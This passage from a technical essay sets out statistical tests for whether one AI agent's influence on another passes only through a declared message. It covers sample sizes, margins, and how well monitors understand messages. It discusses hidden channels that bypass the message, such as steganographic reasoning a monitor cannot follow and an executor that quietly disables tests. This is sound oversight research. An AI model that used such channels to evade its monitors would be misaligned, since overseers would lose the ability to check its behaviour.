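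If the bottleneck binds, the action adds no information about the context beyond what the message gives, so the real contexts are also draws from p(c|m,v). The real log's T is then no more likely to be the largest than any copy's. This holds for any statistic. A poor choice makes the test less likely to find a bypass, but doesn't make false alarms more likely.

With K copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K+1), so a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 copies. An analyst who tests 50 contexts and divides the 5% level equally among them needs at least 999 copies for each context. Retraining a predictor on every copy would take a lot of computation, but training it once on separate episodes avoids that.

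An experimenter who assigns contexts at random knows p(c), but the posterior also depends on how the sender writes. In the coding task with four files and four branches, if the main agent always names the file, the four branches remain equally likely given the message. But if the main agent names the branch instead whenever it is branch 4, then a message that names a file rules out branch 4. Drawing from all four branches would then be wrong, so the analyst also needs the probability that the sender writes each message in each context.

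Small errors in the posterior can add up over N episodes, raising the false-alarm rate by at most √(ND/2), where D is the divergence in nats between the true and assumed posteriors for one episode. With 1,000 episodes and two nearly equally likely contexts, an error of only 0.16 percentage points in each episode's posterior gives a bound of 5 percentage points, though few statistics would come close to it. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, shuffle the observed contexts instead of drawing new ones, and favour shuffles that give each message a context likely to have produced it. They prove that in the worst case this inflates the false-alarm rate no more than the conditional randomisation test does.

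If messages recur, the analyst doesn't need the posterior. Independence means that, among episodes with the same message and view, every pairing of contexts with actions is equally likely. The analyst shuffles the contexts within each such group and computes the p-value as before. The shuffled logs have the same plug-in bias as the real one, so the bias doesn't distort the comparison. In the earlier example with 50 messages and 9,000 episodes, the shuffled logs would give about 0.10 nats with little variation, so a real estimate of 0.11 would stand out. If every message is unique, shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1, so the log can't provide evidence of a bypass.

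### Testing the results of a context swap

After a context swap, the experimenter has two lists of actions for the same message, one for each context. A two-sample test checks whether both lists could come from one distribution. The experimenter shuffles the context labels between the lists and checks whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the differences after shuffling. This requires no posterior over contexts because the experimenter chose the contexts after fixing the message. To combine several messages, the experimenter shuffles the labels within each message and adds up the differences.

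Long texts need another way to measure the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues describe Lopez-Paz and Oquab's method of training a classifier to tell the two lists apart. If the distributions are the same, its accuracy on new examples will be close to 50%. With 400 new actions, half from each context, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above chance. The accuracy also indicates the size of the effect. A true accuracy of 60% means that some set of actions is at least 20 percentage points more likely under one context than under the other (a total variation distance of at least 0.2).

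### How many episodes a test needs

*Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) works out how many samples are needed to test for conditional independence. Suppose the context and the action each have two values. Given a particular message, let p₀₁ be the probability that the context is 0 and the action is 1, and define p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₁₁ likewise. The difference p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀ is zero exactly when the context and action are independent given that message. Four episodes with that message are enough for an unbiased estimate of the squared difference. The test computes this estimate for every message that occurs at least four times, weights frequent messages more heavily, and compares the total with a threshold.

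With n possible messages, the number of episodes needed is proportional to

max( n^(1/2)/ε², min( n^(7/8)/ε, n^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) )

where ε is the total variation distance from the nearest conditionally independent distribution. Enough episodes for the test to be right at least two-thirds of the time is all this promises, but no other test can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

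For 1,000 possible messages and ε = 0.1, roughly the leak from an executor that matches the release branch 60% of the time, the three terms are about 3,200, 4,200 and 5,200. The formula then gives 4,200 episodes, or about four per message. Its constant is unknown, so this is only a rough guide to scale. For a million possible messages, the formula gives about 1.8 million episodes. Ordinary prose allows far more than a million messages, which is another reason to use fixed-form messages or context swaps.

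### Whole conversations as the unit

All these calculations assume independent episodes. Turns in one conversation aren't independent, because they share a context, a memory and often a seed. Suppose 1,000 turns come from 50 conversations of 20 turns each, and the measurements within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The average over all 1,000 turns is then only about as precise as an average over 95 independent turns. An analysis that treats all 1,000 as independent will find far too many bypasses, and its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

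The experimenter should therefore assign and shuffle contexts by conversation. To get a confidence interval, the analyst can repeatedly draw 50 conversations with replacement from the 50 and recompute the estimate each time. In a conditional randomisation test, each new context has to fit all the sender's messages in its conversation.

The right unit of observation can be larger still. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) train pairs of small agents that invent their own signals. They evaluate each pair on thousands of episodes but count it as one observation, because they want to know what the training tends to produce. They also recombine the senders and receivers from ten pairs into 90 combinations, but give no p-values for these because the same agents appear repeatedly. For a claim about one deployed system, the right unit is usually the conversation.

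### Showing that the dependence is small

To show that a bottleneck binds to within a margin, an analyst uses an equivalence test, which reverses the usual hypotheses. The test assumes that the dependence is at least as large as the margin unless the data refute this. The analyst computes a 95% upper confidence bound, a value that falls below the true dependence in at most 5% of experiments, and checks that it is below the margin. With too little data, the bound is high and the system fails the test, so the experimenter now has a reason to collect more.

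In a swap between two contexts, suppose the margin is a 6-point change in the probability of one action. If there is really no change and the action occurs about half the time, about 1,200 runs per context give an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 1 point requires about 43,000. (The intervals in Zhang and Emu's audit of latent channels were too wide for that margin.)

Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples this takes. The estimator that leaves out the true context is an upper bound on the CMI in expectation, and adding 1.645 standard errors to it gives an approximate 95% upper bound. If the receiver's probabilities hardly change with the context, all the log ratios are close to zero, and so is the standard error.

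Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, study a test that must distinguish a CMI of zero from a CMI of at least ε. For values in between, either answer is acceptable. If the CMI is at least ε, the test answers "independent" at most a third of the time, so that answer is evidence that the CMI is below ε. Repeating the test on fresh samples and taking a majority vote reduces the error. With two contexts, two actions, 1,000 messages and ε = 0.01 nats, their formula gives about 60,000 episodes, but it omits constant and logarithmic factors, so it can't show that a particular sample is large enough.

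### Choosing the margin

A margin in bits is hard to judge, so it is better to start from the change in behaviour an overseer could tolerate. Pinsker's inequality relates the two. In the form Canonne and colleagues use, a total variation distance of ε from conditional independence implies a CMI of at least 2ε² nats. A CMI of 0.01 bits is 0.0069 nats, so it allows a distance of up to √(0.0069/2), or 0.059. Knowing the context can therefore shift the action probabilities by up to about 6 percentage points on average from their values given the message alone.

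| Largest tolerable average shift | Margin for the CMI |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.029 bits |
| 6 points | 0.010 bits |
| 3 points | 0.0026 bits |
| 1 point | 0.00029 bits |

A simple case reaches the 6-point figure. With two equally likely branches, an executor that matches the release branch 55.9% of the time has a CMI of 0.01 bits. If the release branch stays the same, an observer who watches about 290 of the executor's actions will see a preference two standard errors from chance.

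Equal shifts in an action's probability can have different CMIs. If two contexts are equally likely and the action's probability is 47% in one and 53% in the other, the CMI is 0.0026 bits. If the probabilities are 0% and 6%, the CMI is 0.031 bits, about twelve times as much. An analyst should therefore report the shift as well as the CMI.

The margin also has to be well below both H(C|M) and H(A|M), which are both upper bounds on the CMI. If a 200-token message leaves only 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the context, every system will pass a test with a margin of 0.01 bits.

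### Rare contexts

In the earlier example, a security incident that the message doesn't mention occurs in one episode out of 1,000. Even if the executor disables a set of tests in exactly those episodes, the CMI is only about 0.011 bits, just above a margin of 0.01 bits. If the incident occurred once in 1,200 episodes, the CMI would be 0.0097 bits and the system would pass.

Individual log ratios can show a rare incident that is hard to see in the average. The log ratio is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, in an episode with an incident and 0.0014 bits in every other episode. Anyone who lists the largest values will notice an incident if the log contains one, but a log of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none.

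If a reaction doesn't appear in an ordinary log of 1,000 independent episodes, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A context that always causes the reaction could then contribute 0.03 bits to the CMI, so the analyst can't rule out a CMI above 0.01 bits, whatever the estimator returns. With 10,000 episodes, the possible contribution falls to 0.004 bits.

Targeted contexts require far fewer runs. If the experimenter puts the incident in half the runs, the same executor has a CMI of 1 bit, and 20 runs are plenty to detect it. If an executor never disables the tests in 300 runs with an incident, the probability that it does so in such a run is below 1% at 95% confidence. The experimenter has to think of the incident beforehand, so the list of contexts to test should begin with those in which a hidden influence would do the most harm.

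### A pass mark of 0.01 bits

Wu and Xiao use a fixed threshold of this kind. Each of their agents has a private state with three possible values and a context with six, and sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence. They want the tokens to describe the state the same way in every context. Their test computes the plug-in CMI between token and context given the state on 10,000 episodes, and an agent passes if the result is below 0.01 bits. The test concerns the sender's tokens rather than the receiver's actions, but the statistical problem is the same.

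They call the threshold conservative because a token can carry up to 2.81 bits. That comparison doesn't show whether 0.01 bits is negligible, since the same value allows an average shift of 6 points in the token probabilities. The sample size is a better argument for the rule. If each episode supplies one token and the agents use all seven in every state, the plug-in bias is

3·5·6/(2·10,000) = 0.0045 nats, or 0.0065 bits

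A sender that ignores the context would score about 0.0065 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and nearly always pass. A sender with a true CMI of 0.01 bits would score about 0.0165 bits and almost never pass. The upward bias makes the rule stricter, so a pass indicates a true value below about 0.006 bits at 95% confidence. If the agents use only two tokens in each state, the bias nearly disappears, and a pass is compatible with true values up to about 0.012 bits. The six contexts are equally likely, so the average gives each of them the same weight.

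The same rule would be very unreliable on many agent logs. In the 50-message example, the bias alone is 0.13 bits with 10,000 episodes, so a perfectly binding bottleneck would fail. The rule also passes every system when every message is unique.

For another question, Wu and Xiao define "negligible" by comparison with a known effect. Some of their agents receive a copy of the last token they sent, and falsifying that copy raises the probability that an agent speaks next by 0.23. Control agents receive a token from an unrelated episode instead. Before looking at the controls' results, the researchers decided that an effect of at most 20% of the original, or about 0.046, could count as no evidence of the same response, but only with ten trained pairs. An effect of at least 50% in the same direction could count as a similar response, and effects between the two thresholds would get no verdict.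 The controls' effect was 0.0000017, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 0.0000069. The interval could be so narrow because the researchers read the speaking probabilities directly from the models instead of counting how often the agents spoke.

### From design to verdict

An experiment on a real pair of agents could combine these methods as follows:

1. Define C, M, V and A, and choose the unit of analysis. Set the margin in percentage points and in bits before collecting any data.
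2. Assign contexts at random and leave part of each out of the message. Check that H(C|M) and H(A|M) are well above the margin. Add targeted runs for rare contexts.
3. Try the procedure on two systems with known answers. For a receiver in a fresh call that gets only M and V, it should report a bypass at most 5% of the time. For a planted leak as large as the margin, it should call the dependence negligible at most 5% of the time.
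4. Use these trials to choose the number of conversations.
5. Test for a bypass by shuffling contexts among identical messages, by conditional randomisation if the posterior is available, or with a two-sample test after context swaps.
6. Compute a 95% upper bound on the dependence, whatever the result of step 5.
7. Examine the episodes with the largest log ratios, and test each targeted context separately, with a correction for the number of tests.

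The results of steps 5 and 6 determine the verdict on the average:

| | Upper bound below the margin | Upper bound above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant dependence** | A bypass exists, but its average effect is negligible | A bypass exists, and its effect may be large |
| **No significant dependence** | The bottleneck binds to within the margin | No verdict without more data |

A large effect in a targeted context shows that a bypass exists even if the average is below the margin. The verdict should also name the contexts and messages it covers. For the coding task, the verdict might be that, with 95% confidence, changing the release branch shifts the executor's choice of branch by less than 6 percentage points when the message names only the file.

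## What independence given the message does not show

Even when a bottleneck binds, the message may lack information the task requires, and someone who reads it may not know what influenced the receiver's actions. This is because the value of I(C;A|M,V) doesn't depend on which actions were correct or on who can understand the message.

### When the message lacks the answer

A binding bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the message is sufficient for the task. The message is sufficient if I(C;Y|M,V) is zero, where Y is the correct action. Xie and colleagues call this condition Bayes sufficiency.

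In the two-bit coding example, suppose the executor runs in a fresh call and reads a message that names only the buggy file. It edits that file and picks a branch by tossing a coin, so I(C;A|M,V) = 0. But if the task also requires the release branch, which can be determined from the context but not from the message, then I(C;Y|M,V) = 1 bit and the executor gets the task right half the time.

| Message names | Executor's source for the branch | Task requires | I(C;A\|M,V) | I(C;Y\|M,V) |
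|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Coin toss | File and branch | 0 | 1 bit |
| File | Leak, right 90% of the time | File and branch | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| File | Leak, right 90% of the time | File only | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| File and branch | Message | File and branch | 0 | 0 |

(In the last row the message reveals the whole context, so both values would be zero for any executor.)

A bypass can make up for a poor message. The executor gets the file and the branch right 90% of the time with the leak, but accuracy will fall to 50% if an engineer closes it.

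### What a message costs when it leaves something out

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a CMI of this kind equals a loss in performance. They score predictions of the correct answer with a logarithmic penalty, like the loss used earlier for the two predictors of the receiver's action. The lowest possible average penalty is H(Y|M,V) with only M and V, and H(Y|C,M,V) with the private context as well. The difference is

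H(Y|M,V) − H(Y|C,M,V) = I(C;Y|M,V)

In the example, an ideal reader of the message puts 50% on each branch and has a logarithmic penalty of 1 bit, while a reader of the context has no penalty. Other penalties give other measures of the same loss. Under the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between the two readers' probabilities. In a relay of several agents, the logarithmic losses add up. The loss at each handoff is the information about Y that the incoming message had and the outgoing one lacks, and later agents can't restore it without a new source.

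Ao and colleagues define M as everything that reaches the final agent, by whatever route, so by definition the sender's context can affect that agent's actions only through M. If the executor copies the checked-out branch, that branch counts as part of M, and the loss is 0.47 bits instead of 1. To find out what the declared message lacks, an analyst has to exclude such routes from M.

They also tested relays on 200 four-option questions from MMLU. Only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, so the message was a bottleneck by construction. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy was 90.7% for a single agent, 41.2% for a relay of two, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five.

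Much of this drop probably comes from the instructions. In the relay of three, the first agent had to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it, and did not have to repeat the options. Accuracy was 75.2% when the agents passed on a probability for each option, compared with 58.1% for prose on the same 50 questions. Missing information also cannot explain the whole result for five agents, because guessing would get about 25% right.

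The theorem implies that an ideal decision maker with all the information does at least as well as any team that shares it, but real executors don't behave this way. In the ContextBench experiment by Xie and colleagues, the executor did far worse with the raw context than with the short message written from it, even though the raw context contained at least as much information about the right action.

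### Content not sent, not taken up or not acted on

A wrong answer from a binding system can therefore have several causes. Chu and Shen built tasks that distinguish failures of sufficiency (whether the message format can carry what the decision requires), selection (whether the sender picks the relevant facts) and utilisation (whether the recipient uses them correctly).

They test sufficiency on a task of matching orders to products. The combined predictions were right in 44 of 60 cases when agents reported only their own probabilities of a match, but a model got all 60 right when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the message format.

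In the test of selection, one agent had a table with a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and another knew which code mattered. With a budget of 64 tokens, a fixed rule that sent as many rows as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. That score reflects the token limit more than poor judgement by an agent. When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. A small Gemma model failed more clearly at selection, leaving out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges where it was supposed to ask for an entry.

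A receiver can fail to use the context even when it has been given all of it. Chu and Shen compressed a table of 1,024 entries to fit within 256 tokens and delivered all of it together with the code, so I(C;Y|M,V) was zero. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still got only 22 of 25 cases right. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it got all 25.

Xie and colleagues divide the loss along similar lines, but in bits. Let Z be the executor's internal idea of what it should do. In the notation used here, the three losses are:

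- Not sent: I(C;Y|V) − I(M;Y|V)
- Not taken up: I(M;Y|V) − I(Z;Y|V)
- Not acted on: I(Z;Y|V) − I(A;Y|V)

If the sender computes M from C, the loss from content not sent equals I(C;Y|M,V). None of the losses can be negative if information about the correct action reaches the executor only through M and V. The method assumes that the bottleneck binds, so it can't be used to prove it. With the branch leak, for example, the message carries 1 bit of information about the correct action, while the executor's action carries 1.53 bits. The losses after the message then add up to −0.53 bits, because the executor also gets information through the leak.

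To study losses on the receiver's side, they gave the same messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 to eight receivers on ContextBench. Since every receiver had the same messages, differences in what the sender left out can't explain the differences between them. Four of the receivers show the range:

| Receiver | Right target | Right action, when the target was right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
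| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

(The columns don't multiply exactly because they cover somewhat different sets of steps.)

GLM-5 found the right target slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1 but got both parts right about half as often. In a similar replay with messages from another sender, the failing receivers chose to read a file when only an edit was scored as correct. Since a careful programmer might also read a file before editing it, the scoring may account for some of this loss. Either way, a receiver that nearly always reads could satisfy I(C;A|M,V) = 0 while failing almost every step.

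Xie and colleagues also prove that a sufficient message can be nearly useless to a limited receiver. In their example, the receiver must decide whether a number from 0 to 2m − 1 is in the upper half, and it can only compare the number it sees with a threshold. That is enough if it sees the original number. The message renumbers the lower half as 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the upper half as 1, 3, 5 and so on. It still determines the answer exactly, but no threshold separates even numbers from odd ones, so the receiver's error rate is at least (m − 1)/(2m). This lower bound is 40% for ten numbers and approaches 50% as m grows. In a practical version of the test, they rewrote messages less directly while keeping the same content. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench (a customer-service benchmark), 6.0 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and did not change on BFCL (a benchmark of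 function calls).

These limits help explain why messages from the larger Qwen model helped the executor on ContextBench but hurt it on ToolSandbox. Both effects reversed when the sender was the same size as the executor. Accuracy fell from 0.633 with the executor alone to 0.565 on ContextBench, and rose from 0.889 to 0.917 on ToolSandbox. Across 41 comparisons, a stronger sender tended to help when the executor alone scored below about 0.63 and to hurt when it scored higher. τ-bench was an exception, where the executor alone scored only 0.139 but the stronger sender still hurt slightly. In all these arrangements, the executor gets only its local view and the message under the framework, so a designer can't use whether the bottleneck binds to predict whether the message will help.

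More influence through the message does not always help either. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents answer a question independently, then let one revise its answer after hearing from the other. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, they measured how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected a wrong answer when its partner was right, and how often it kept a right answer when its partner was wrong.

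| What the partner sent | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Its answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Its full reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

The full reasoning was more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Estimated accuracy over the whole set was 70.9% with full reasoning and 70.3% with no message, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Telling the receiver to verify claims step by step made it keep more of its right answers and correct fewer of its wrong ones.

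### What a reader of the message knows

A reviewer can read every message in a binding system without understanding them all. I(C;A|M,V) conditions on the exact token string, so everything the string determines counts as known, however hard it is to work out. In their work on monitoring chain-of-thought, Anwar and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning can help a limited monitor more than its output does, even if the output contains more Shannon information, because the reasoning puts that information in a usable form.

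This matters even when the message conceals nothing. Suppose the executor receives the earlier message, "use the branch we cut after the login fix", and can look up the repository's history. It picks the right branch every time, and I(C;A|M,V) = 0. But a reviewer who doesn't know the history can read the whole message and still not know which branch it refers to.

One remedy is to condition on what the reader understands. Let R be her answers to a fixed list of questions about each message, such as which file and which branch it calls for, with "can't tell" as an option. Then

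I(C;A|R,V)

measures the remaining dependence between the private context and the action, given what she understood. In the example it is 1 bit if two branches are equally likely, and zero for a colleague who knows the history and can name the branch.

R, the reader's answers, is a coarsened version of the message, so a positive I(C;A|R,V) doesn't prove that anything travelled outside the message. An analyst can tell more by also computing I(C;A|M,V). If that is zero and I(C;A|R,V) is 1 bit, the information was in the message and the reader missed it. The answers also repeat often enough to estimate I(C;A|R,V) by counting. The reader must answer before she sees the private context or the action. If the questions leave out something she understood, the estimate may be too high.

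A reader who understands every word of a message may still not know which part affected the receiver's actions. As Zhang and Emu note, decoding something from a message doesn't show that the receiver used it. In the coding system, a message might contain a file name, a description of the bug and a warning about a deadline, and the executor might respond only to the file name. A reviewer can check this by changing one part of the message at a time and rerunning the executor.

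### Comparing the receiver with a monitor

It can be hard to write down what a reader understands, especially when the reader is another model. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) instead compare how useful a message is to the receiver with how useful it is to a trusted monitor of similar ability that doesn't share any private code the sender and receiver may have.

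The auditor chooses a question whose answer is known and a way to score responses, such as accuracy. For each reader, the gain is the best average score it can achieve with the message minus the best it can achieve without it. Then

gap = receiver's gain − monitor's gain
normalised gap = 1 − (monitor's gain / receiver's gain)

Suppose the question is which of two branches to release from. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% and leaves the monitor's at 50%, the gap is 50 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1. If the message instead raises the monitor's accuracy to 75%, the normalised gap is 0.5.

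In the experiments, one model both wrote the text and acted as the receiver. When the monitor was an identical copy, the normalised gap was close to zero. When the researchers trained a model to reason in terms that an otherwise similar monitor hadn't learned, the gap reached 0.92. Two other pairs, in which the monitor lacked the same number of terms, had gaps of 0.29 and 0.70, so counting unfamiliar terms is a poor substitute for testing the monitor. Giving the monitor more tokens for reasoning narrowed the gap.

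The gap also depended on the task. With one set of altered reasoning texts, it stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer to the original problem, but grew large when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being evaluated. A monitor may therefore get the right answer from a message and still miss what it was meant to detect.

A weaker monitor can gain more from the message than the receiver does simply because it starts from a lower score. In a test with information that any capable reader could access, the receiver and the monitor both reached 88% accuracy with the message, but the normalised gap was −1.00. The receiver had gained 11 points, so the monitor must have gained 22. An auditor should report both readers' scores with and without the message, because a difference in starting points could otherwise hide a real gap in understanding.

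The method requires an auditor who can intercept the message, replay it to both readers, evaluate their responses without real consequences, and see the message's effects within the test. It doesn't test for channels that bypass the message. If each reader receives only the message and the question, the comparison omits any scratch file that guides the executor in deployment. The gap also measures what the receiver could do with the message when asked a particular question, which may differ from what it did in the original episode.

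An auditor who cares about the receiver's real behaviour can have the monitor predict the receiver's action. If the bottleneck binds, the receiver's own probabilities, p(a|m,v), are the best possible predictions from the message and view. Under a logarithmic penalty, the monitor's average penalty exceeds the receiver's by exactly the monitor's misfit, which here measures how far the monitor's predictions are from the receiver's probabilities. The same quantity produces false bypasses when an analyst estimates the CMI from two predictors.

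### When the value depends on who reads

One objection to these measures is that they depend on the reader as well as the system. I(C;A|M,V) has one true value for a given pair of agents, mix of tasks and set of prompts, but a measure that involves a reader changes when the reviewer learns the repository's history or an operator upgrades the monitor. A developer could also pick a reader who makes the messages look clear.

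Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reply that older definitions of hidden communication also depend on what the observer knows and can compute. The exact-string measure depends on these things too. It corresponds to an ideal reader that no overseer has, one who knows exactly how the receiver responds to every possible message and has unlimited time to compute.

The dependence is also large enough to matter in practice. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models incomplete reasoning texts and measured how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 texts from 12 reasoning models, the texts from the highest-performing and the most efficient models helped the weaker models least. The measure also predicted how well weak monitors could check step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and logic, though it was less predictive for reasoning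 that relied on facts. If this holds for messages between agents, upgrading the sender could make its messages harder for the existing monitor to follow even if I(C;A|M,V) stays at zero.

The objection is a good reason to keep the two measurements separate. An analyst should condition on the exact string to establish that the message is the only route, because otherwise information that the reader missed in the message would look like information that bypassed it. To establish that someone can oversee the channel, the analyst should test the person or model that will do the reviewing, choose that reader before seeing any results, and repeat the test whenever the sender, receiver or reader changes.
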